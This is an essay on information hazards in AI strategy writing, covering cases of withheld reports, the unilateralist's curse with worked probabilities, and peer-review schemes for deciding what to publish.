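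When Ajeya Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked readers to limit how they shared it. Her reasons were that the conclusions did not yet represent her employer's institutional view and that the report might well contain errors, not that an adversary might use it. She had written most of it before July and had not yet worked in all the feedback she had received since, and many of the numbers were still changing.

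Cotra's request that people not publicise her draft report carelessly did not stop serious discussion, which she had invited. The *Alignment Newsletter* covered the report less than four weeks later, and dozens of essays have cited it since. It was more than 200 pages long and still a draft when Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarised it. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had looked at Cotra's work when he made the forecasts in his 2021 story, so the draft helped shape a scenario that many more people read.

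If Cotra had been worried about information hazards, this arrangement would have done little to prevent them. Anyone doing serious research on AI forecasting could open the folder, including government researchers. Sharing work quietly mostly keeps out casual readers, who are unlikely to build or sabotage anything. It does help against evocation hazard, since a chart on social media can stick in people's minds long after they have forgotten the uncertainty around it.

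### Reasons other than danger

The cases look different once we separate the subjects and the reasons.

| Case | Subject | Held back from | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2018 | Technical research | Everyone outside, by default | No fixed end | Faster research; risk of advancing AI |
| Conjecture, 2022 | Technical research | Whoever project leaders and the coordinator excluded | No fixed end | Risk of bringing AGI sooner |
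| Harris and Harris, 2025 | Security and strategy | Public readers | No fixed end | Cheap and damaging attacks |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Strategic forecast | Everyone | Three years and eight months | "Chickened out" |
| Cotra, 2020 | Forecast used in strategy | Casual readers on social media | While it was a draft | Possible errors; not her employer's view |

Of the three cases closest to strategy, only the Harris brothers' report clearly involves an information hazard, and they cut mainly technical material. None of the five is a documented case of someone suppressing a general strategic argument, such as a claim about decisive advantage, because a rival government might act on it. Habryka came close when he hesitated to promote Jones's post on overhangs, but he decided to promote it.

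Stated reasons for withholding information are not always complete. A company would want to hide information that could speed up AI from its competitors anyway, so a policy like Conjecture's would make commercial sense even for a firm with no interest in safety. A consulting firm that offers further detail on request may win clients that way. These incentives don't show that anyone was insincere, but they mean an outsider can't tell from the secrecy alone how dangerous the information was.

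Big laboratories have mixed motives too. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), OpenAI predicted in its charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". OpenAI was still a nonprofit then. It now has products to sell, so when it publishes less about a method, outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or competition is the cause.

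### What did the withholding achieve?

In the same article, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed MIRI's policy partly because it would generate "data for the community" about the effects of such a step. Eight years later, there is less of this data than he might have hoped, and a policy of secrecy also hides most of the information needed to evaluate it.

Soares had feared that secrecy would hurt MIRI's recruitment, but the 2018 review reported three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and increasing returns from recruiting. This is weak evidence that secrecy did little harm to recruitment, because most of that progress came before the policy could have had much effect, and MIRI had been working hard to make up for the expected loss.

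Soares and Yudkowsky later came to feel that their efforts on alignment had failed, and in its 2024 strategy update MIRI turned towards policy and outreach, which in 2018 it had described as other people's strength. With hindsight, the danger that MIRI's insights would speed up AI was probably small, because the insights it hoped for mostly didn't arrive. The nondisclosure policy may still have been reasonable given what Soares knew in 2018. But other people can avoid repeating failed research if they know about it, and an institute that discloses little by default will tend to keep its failures private too. Outreach also required MIRI to persuade strangers, and for several years it had given them less new work to judge it by.

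Delay becomes steadily less useful if others are working on the same problem. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody else finds a withheld result, the chance that someone has found it after three years is about 49 per cent. Once someone has, the original author's silence no longer protects anyone, and the second discoverer has spent months repeating the work. Waiting therefore makes most sense when a fixed event will reduce the danger, such as the repair of a vulnerable building, and less sense when the author only hopes that things will improve.

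The Harris brothers' redactions were clearly meant to keep details from attackers, and they may have worked, though we can't know whether an attacker would have used those details. The drawbacks are easier to see, because several people had to respond to claims they could not examine.

A former OpenAI researcher had described two ways attackers could steal the company's models, but the version Perrigo saw gave no specifics. OpenAI answered that it was "not entirely clear" what the claims referred to and that they seemed outdated. Without the details, the public could not tell whether OpenAI had fixed the flaws, had never had them or was avoiding the question.

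Perrigo also asked Greg Allen, a specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who agreed that American AI companies were badly outmatched by Chinese intelligence and pointed to a publicly known case in which criminals had broken into the chip maker Nvidia. His answer supports the brothers' general point but does not confirm the particular attacks, which they believe every well-known assessment had overlooked. Claims to have found something all the other experts missed most need independent checking, and only people with the full text could check this one.

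Private warnings have a different weakness because the recipient can ignore them. The former researcher said one of the two flaws at OpenAI had already come up on the company's internal message system and gone unaddressed for months. People who report software flaws often deal with this by setting a date for publishing them. A strategy author can't do that so easily, because threatening to publish a rival's best means of attack would harm the people she is trying to protect.

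Leopold Aschenbrenner also gave a private warning while at OpenAI. Harris and Harris recount that he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security and that OpenAI later dismissed him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. Soon afterwards he published *Situational Awareness*, so the subject did not stay private for long. He might have published even if OpenAI had acted on the memo, since he had a great deal to say on other subjects.

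Giving officials the full text may also achieve less than an author hopes. Fourteen months after the Harris brothers published, *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) found that the US government still did not formally count data centres as critical infrastructure. As a result, no federal agency was responsible for studying new risks to them, working with the industry or leading the response to an attack. The White House may have acted on the brothers' advice in ways that outsiders can't see, but an author who wanted to warn the defenders privately had no single responsible office to write to.

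That gap helps explain why a second group, the American Security Project, discussed the industry's most serious vulnerabilities in a public report. It wanted a new federal framework, which requires support from legislators, companies and voters, and a confidential letter would not have reached most of them. The Harris brothers wanted particular buildings made safer, so a short list of readers could be enough.

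### Silence that leaves no record

These cases are a biased sample of what authors have withheld, because an analyst who decides an idea is too dangerous and never mentions it leaves nothing for others to find. We know about Kokotajlo's missing chapters only because he told us about them when he was publishing their replacement and no longer had a reason to keep quiet.

Silence looks less effective than it is because only its failures become known. Suppose 40 analysts each keep a dangerous idea to themselves, and four of the ideas later come out because somebody finds a draft or an author confesses. A historian would find only those four cases and might conclude that silence always fails, even though it worked for the other 36 analysts.

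It also makes silence look less harmful than it is. Some of those 36 ideas were probably mistaken, and a critic could have corrected them quickly. Others might have given two governments a reason to talk. Nobody counts these losses either, because nobody knows what the missing papers contained. Historians therefore can't fix the problem by assuming that silence is better than it looks.

Some kinds of withholding are much easier to find than others. Readers can see deletions marked by rows of asterisks, and organisations announce their policies when they want others to follow them. Replacing "could cripple" with "could affect" leaves no trace unless somebody kept the earlier draft, so softening is probably the most common form and the worst documented. Outsiders can study even less of the work done inside governments and companies, because an employer's rules can keep a paper secret whether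 or not anyone thinks it is hazardous.

The documented cases come mostly from a small circle of American and British writers who discuss information hazards openly and are used to explaining themselves online. Several of them know one another, and Kokotajlo appears as an author who stopped early, a reader of Cotra's draft and an adviser on Conjecture's policy. Chinese analysts may make similar decisions for different reasons, including fear of their own government, and very few could safely publish an account of what they left out.

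## How can an author judge what to publish, and who else should decide?

In most documented cases, a single author or organisation decided what to hold back. This is risky even if everyone means well. Several people may have the same idea at about the same time, and it becomes public as soon as one of them publishes, even if the others would have held it back. When any one of many people can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about acting, so harmful acts happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

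One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it. They knew this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa, but thought it more important to break the secrecy that left nuclear policy to a small elite.

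### Ten authors and one paper

Suppose ten authors could each publish the same paper, and its true value to the world is −1, where 0 means no effect. Each author's estimate is the true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, and she publishes if her estimate is above zero. Her error must therefore be greater than 1, which has a probability of 16 per cent. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.84 to the tenth power, or about 18 per cent, so the harmful paper appears 82 per cent of the time. With only four authors, it would still appear half the time.

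None of these authors is selfish, and their estimates are too low as often as too high. But a single author with a high estimate can publish the paper, and the others cannot stop it. If the ten voted and published only when at least six approved, the paper would appear about 0.2 per cent of the time.

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite failure, where useful papers go unpublished. Suppose the paper's true value is +1 and any of the ten can block it. Each has an 84 per cent chance of approving it, so all ten approve only 18 per cent of the time. Under a majority vote, it would be published 99 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this veto to the one in the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can block a resolution.

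The ability to act alone does no harm when the information is beneficial. Rendall and colleagues point out that if one state learns how to align AI and shares the method, other states will probably adopt it.

### Judges who think alike

Voting works so well in this example because the ten errors are independent. But people who write about AI strategy read the same papers and often know one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows what happens to the harmful paper when all ten authors share part of their error.

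| Part of the error's variance that all ten share | At least one publishes | At least six approve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 0.2% |
| Half | 54% | 8% |
| All | 16% | 16% |

The more alike authors think, the lower the risk from a single overly optimistic author, but the less a vote helps. If they all make exactly the same error, asking ten of them is no better than asking one.

The table assumes the group is as likely to underrate a paper as to overrate it. Strategy authors may lean towards publishing because they gain readers and standing from it. If all ten overrate the paper by 1 on top of their independent errors, each approves it half the time. A majority approves it 38 per cent of the time, and at least one author almost always publishes. Inviting people who gain nothing from publication might help, but inviting more strategists with the same leaning would not.

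### How far should an author discount her own view?

An author who can't hold a vote can still correct for the unilateralist's curse. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, an author's decision matters only if nobody else publishes. If nine other people had the idea and kept quiet, they may have seen a problem that she missed.

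Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious an author should be if harmful and useful papers are equally common and the papers' values vary as much as the authors' errors in estimating them. A lone author should publish if she estimates the paper's value to be above zero. If two authors could each publish it independently, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and if four could, an estimate of 1. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten. If all ten follow that rule, a paper worth −1 appears 6 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent if each publishes at any estimate above zero. A paper worth +1 still appears more than 97 per cent of the time.

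If only one of the ten follows the rule, the chance that the harmful paper appears falls only from 82 per cent to 79 per cent. An author's caution therefore does much more good when others share the same norm. Bostrom and colleagues propose such a norm, the principle of conformity, under which each person should act alone rarely enough that the unilateralist's curse would disappear if everyone did the same.

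The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that sensible authors would correct for the curse anyway. But they can't just take the others' silence as a warning. If everyone stayed silent for that reason, an author could learn nothing about the paper from the others' silence, and she would be right to trust her own judgement again. In the stable outcome the post describes, each author who likes the paper publishes it only some of the time. With 15 authors whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, that probability is about 15 per cent.

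In that case, a harmful paper would still appear 43 per cent of the time, and a useful one would stay unpublished 18 per cent of the time. This is much better than if all 15 followed their own impressions, since a harmful paper would then appear 99 per cent of the time. But a majority vote would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, so authors who can safely consult one another should do so.

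Some people think the curse is overrated. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that history does not clearly favour conformity. For example, most people with access to the Pentagon Papers would presumably have voted against Daniel Ellsberg leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede the point about history, but reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add that strong pressure to conform may once have made independent action too rare, so that the curse brought it closer to the right level. By that reasoning, an official who could lose her job for speaking should discount her own view less than a think-tank analyst whose employer rewards publication.

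Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the first of the race models, thinks institutions often control the unilateralist's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) gives the example of a chemist who finds a promising drug and can pass it on even if she is too optimistic, because later tests check for side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. Unlike a list of targets, a strategic argument faces something like a later test, since officials have to find it convincing before they act on it.

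### Cotra's survey

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra wanted her employer, Open Philanthropy, to fund research on what language models could do in practice. She expected this to bring powerful AI somewhat sooner, but thought the better understanding would be worth it. To check whether she was alone in thinking so, she wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full time on AI risk for several years. Their workplaces included universities, AI companies, policy groups and MIRI.

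Thirty people replied. Eleven were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, supporters would have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18.

First reactions were less favourable. Only 16 of the 30 instinctively liked the plan, and 11 felt torn. Some people may have come to favour the plan after thinking it through, while others may have given Cotra the benefit of the doubt.

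One critic argued that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had great influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself, and opened her email by saying she wanted to launch the programme. The survey was not anonymous, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to agree with her. In Cotra's defence, she tried to include the main schools of thought and asked respondents to name any she had missed, but nobody named one. She also asked how independent their views were, and 25 of the 30 rated themselves four or five out of five. But people can form their views independently of Cotra and still share the assumptions of their field.

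The survey is good evidence that others agreed with Cotra, but weaker evidence that she was right. It also gave her answers that a funder can use to improve a plan. Oliver Habryka, for example, thought the programme would be bad if it paid for a $5 million training run on game environments, but probably good if it paid only for projects costing less than about $1 million.

Cotra could describe her plan to 47 people without doing any harm, but sending a dangerous finding to that many people would spread it. An author with such a finding can ask most of the people she consults about a general description and show the full text to only a few.

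### Questions to ask before publishing

Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to think about hazards before they begin the work, when there is nothing to leak. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an essay on biology, argues that scientific incentives discourage people from seeking advice that early. Someone writing a strategy paper can ask five questions before starting, and again once they have a draft.

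Lewis and colleagues suggest comparing the information an author might publish with what is already widely available. If an attacker needs several pieces of information, the one that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and any one piece matters less while many others are missing. The biology essay leaves out the citations in one paragraph to avoid creating an attention hazard.

**Who gains most?** Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, since weaker groups may gain more.

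**How soon would others find it?** The longer this is likely to take, the more time silence gives defenders to prepare.

**Would a less specific version do the same good?** To answer this, the author has to decide who should act on the paper and what those people need to know.

**Can the author undo the release?** She can publish a withheld passage later, but she can't withdraw one that people have copied, which favours releasing less at first unless the warning is urgent. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and researchers on responsible AI, lists several ways to wait. An author can set a release date, set a date to reconsider, or wait for an event such as another group being about to publish. If she is worried about losing credit, she can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but she can use it later to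 prove that she had already written it.

Partnership on AI also suggests that the author imagine regretting, a year later, that she published, then imagine regretting that she didn't, and explain what went wrong in each case. Considering both helps because the harm from not publishing is otherwise easy to overlook.

### A paper on a rival's data centres

Suppose an analyst in Country A has used satellite images to study Country B's data centres. Her draft estimates that B has a third as much AI computing power as A, although officials in A have been saying two thirds. It also gives the coordinates of 20 sites, and explains that one large site depends on equipment that B would need months to replace.

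Some of this may already be public. Epoch AI's open database of data centres, built from satellite images, permits and company statements, covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, according to its *Methodology*. Coverage is much thinner in some countries. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, are Chinese. If B publishes as little as China does, many of the analyst's coordinates could be new.

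The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* could also do a lot of good. Its case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, found discrepancies between what companies announced and what was visible from above. The report recommends satellite images as one way to check whether countries are keeping future AI agreements. The images can show cooling equipment, power supplies and construction, but not the chips inside, so an estimate of computing power needs a wide range.

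Others would probably find the sites before long. The Stanley Center, an American peace and security foundation, notes that a 2021 *Washington Post* story about a new Chinese missile field featured an undergraduate's analysis of satellite images. Large buildings with rows of cooling units should not be much harder to find than a missile field. Finding the weak point would take longer, because it requires engineering knowledge as well as images.

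| | Total computing power | Coordinates | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new | A lower figure than officials use | Perhaps half the sites | Nearly everything |
| Who gains most | Legislators and negotiators | Other analysts, but also small hostile groups | Anyone planning an attack |
| How soon others would find it | Months | Months | Perhaps years |
| Less specific version | A range | Totals by region | None worth publishing |
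| Can she undo it? | No | No | No |

She should publish the total as a range, explain how she estimated it, replace the coordinates with regional totals and cut the weak point. If a region has only one site, she should combine it with a neighbouring region so that readers can't work out that site's capacity.

Comparing the two imagined regrets supports this decision. She might regret publishing the total if B's leaders reacted to their weak position by speeding up. But B already knows its own computing power, and the race models mostly suggest that disclosing a large gap makes a race safer. She might regret staying silent if A rushed to beat an exaggerated rival, as the United States did during the missile gap. This second regret seems more likely, since officials in A are already using a figure twice as high as hers.

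If the weak point were in a data centre in her own country, she should tell its operator. But telling A's government about a weak point in B could help it plan an attack. Telling B would help it make repairs, but might be illegal and would be hard to keep secret. She should probably tell nobody.

Other people can't fully check her total without the list of sites. She could show the list to two or three independent image analysts, who could then say publicly whether they agree with her estimate. She could release the list once public databases include the same sites.

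Ideally, before calculating the total, she would have promised to publish it, so that readers could not treat her silence as a sign that B was close behind. The promise is risky because the total might show that it was. If she is unwilling to publish a worrying result, it would be better not to start the estimate.

### Who should review such papers?

Analysts of nuclear weapons have faced similar decisions about satellite images. At a July 2019 workshop, summarised in the Stanley Center's *The Gray Spectrum*, analysts, journalists and people from satellite companies saw value in a code of ethics and in peer groups that could help with difficult decisions. Open Nuclear Network's *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence* (OSINT is open-source intelligence) reports a "hunger" for such help. An analyst of AI data centres could start by consulting these people, who know the images and the danger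 of revealing too much.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal in AI. A committee of at least three would have to approve before researchers withhold anything. It would normally include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not work on the study and an outside expert. They would state who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, how much to release, and when to reconsider. Omitting any of these would by itself be a reason to refuse the restriction.

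The committee would choose among full publication, publication with redactions, access for approved outsiders, and delayed publication. A public log would list the committee members and the kinds of material they had withheld. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then review it.

This proposal makes secrecy harder to abuse, because particular people have to defend it in public. But the log could create an attention hazard. Attackers who read that the data-centre analyst had withheld "a vulnerability at one site" would know there was something to look for. A vaguer entry would be safer but harder to challenge.

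Giving each organisation its own committee would not remove the unilateralist's curse either. Suppose ten organisations have the harmful paper from the earlier example, and each asks its own committee of three to vote. Each committee wrongly approves the paper about 7 per cent of the time, so at least one of the ten approves it about half the time. If all ten organisations used the same committee, the paper would be published only about 7 per cent of the time.

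Another suggestion, from the effective altruism community, is to ask at least five peers from different organisations. A shared panel of five would wrongly approve the harmful paper about 3 per cent of the time if its members' errors were independent. To help keep their errors independent, reviewers should give their opinions before seeing one another's. At least one reviewer should know how officials in the rival country are likely to read the paper. Partnership on AI has proposed a standing pool of outside experts who would sign confidentiality agreements, which would suit small organisations that can't run a committee. The Partnership also warns that reviewers can become gatekeepers and that slow reviews tempt researchers to avoid the process.

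Conferences could also require review. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, send evidence too risky to publish to a confidential panel. For the most sensitive subjects, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, the panel would have five to seven members. This would help with experiments, but someone writing about strategy can usually publish on a website without a conference's approval.

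A government could close that gap by making review compulsory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers submit their results to official verification authorities before publication. It cites American laws that classify nuclear weapon designs by default and let the government block publication of some patent applications. The proposal concerns technical research under an agreed restriction, and extending it to strategy would be much riskier. An official reviewing the data-centre paper would decide whether the public could see evidence against the government's own figures. And if each country had its own reviewers, a paper that one country blocked could still appear in another.

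### A review scheme in use

The clearest example of such a scheme adopted in 2025 or 2026 comes from biology. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, and two colleagues used AI to redesign toxins such as ricin. DNA companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, but their screening missed nearly all of the redesigned ones. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the researchers took their paper to a workshop in October 2023, where a biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised them that they probably should not distribute it.

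According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies and others on better screening, and they delayed publication until the improvements were widely in use. They also consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that others could repeat and extend the work, and some wanted more restraint.

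The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, with some of the data and code held back. The nonprofit IBBIS keeps the restricted material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews their requests. Approved applicants sign an agreement before they receive anything. The scheme allows the material to be released once the danger falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. As far as Microsoft knows, no leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

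This scheme solves several problems that strategy authors have struggled with. They no longer control who sees the evidence, other experts can still check it, and the restrictions can end. An organisation like IBBIS could hold the data-centre analyst's coordinates on the same terms.

But it worked partly because the DNA companies could improve their screening before the public learned of the flaw. It would help much less with a claim that the winner of the AI race will dominate everyone else, because there is no fix that companies could make before the claim is published. As of December 2026, no comparable scheme seems to be in use for AI strategy, so the analyst would have to find her own reviewers and persuade someone to hold her data.
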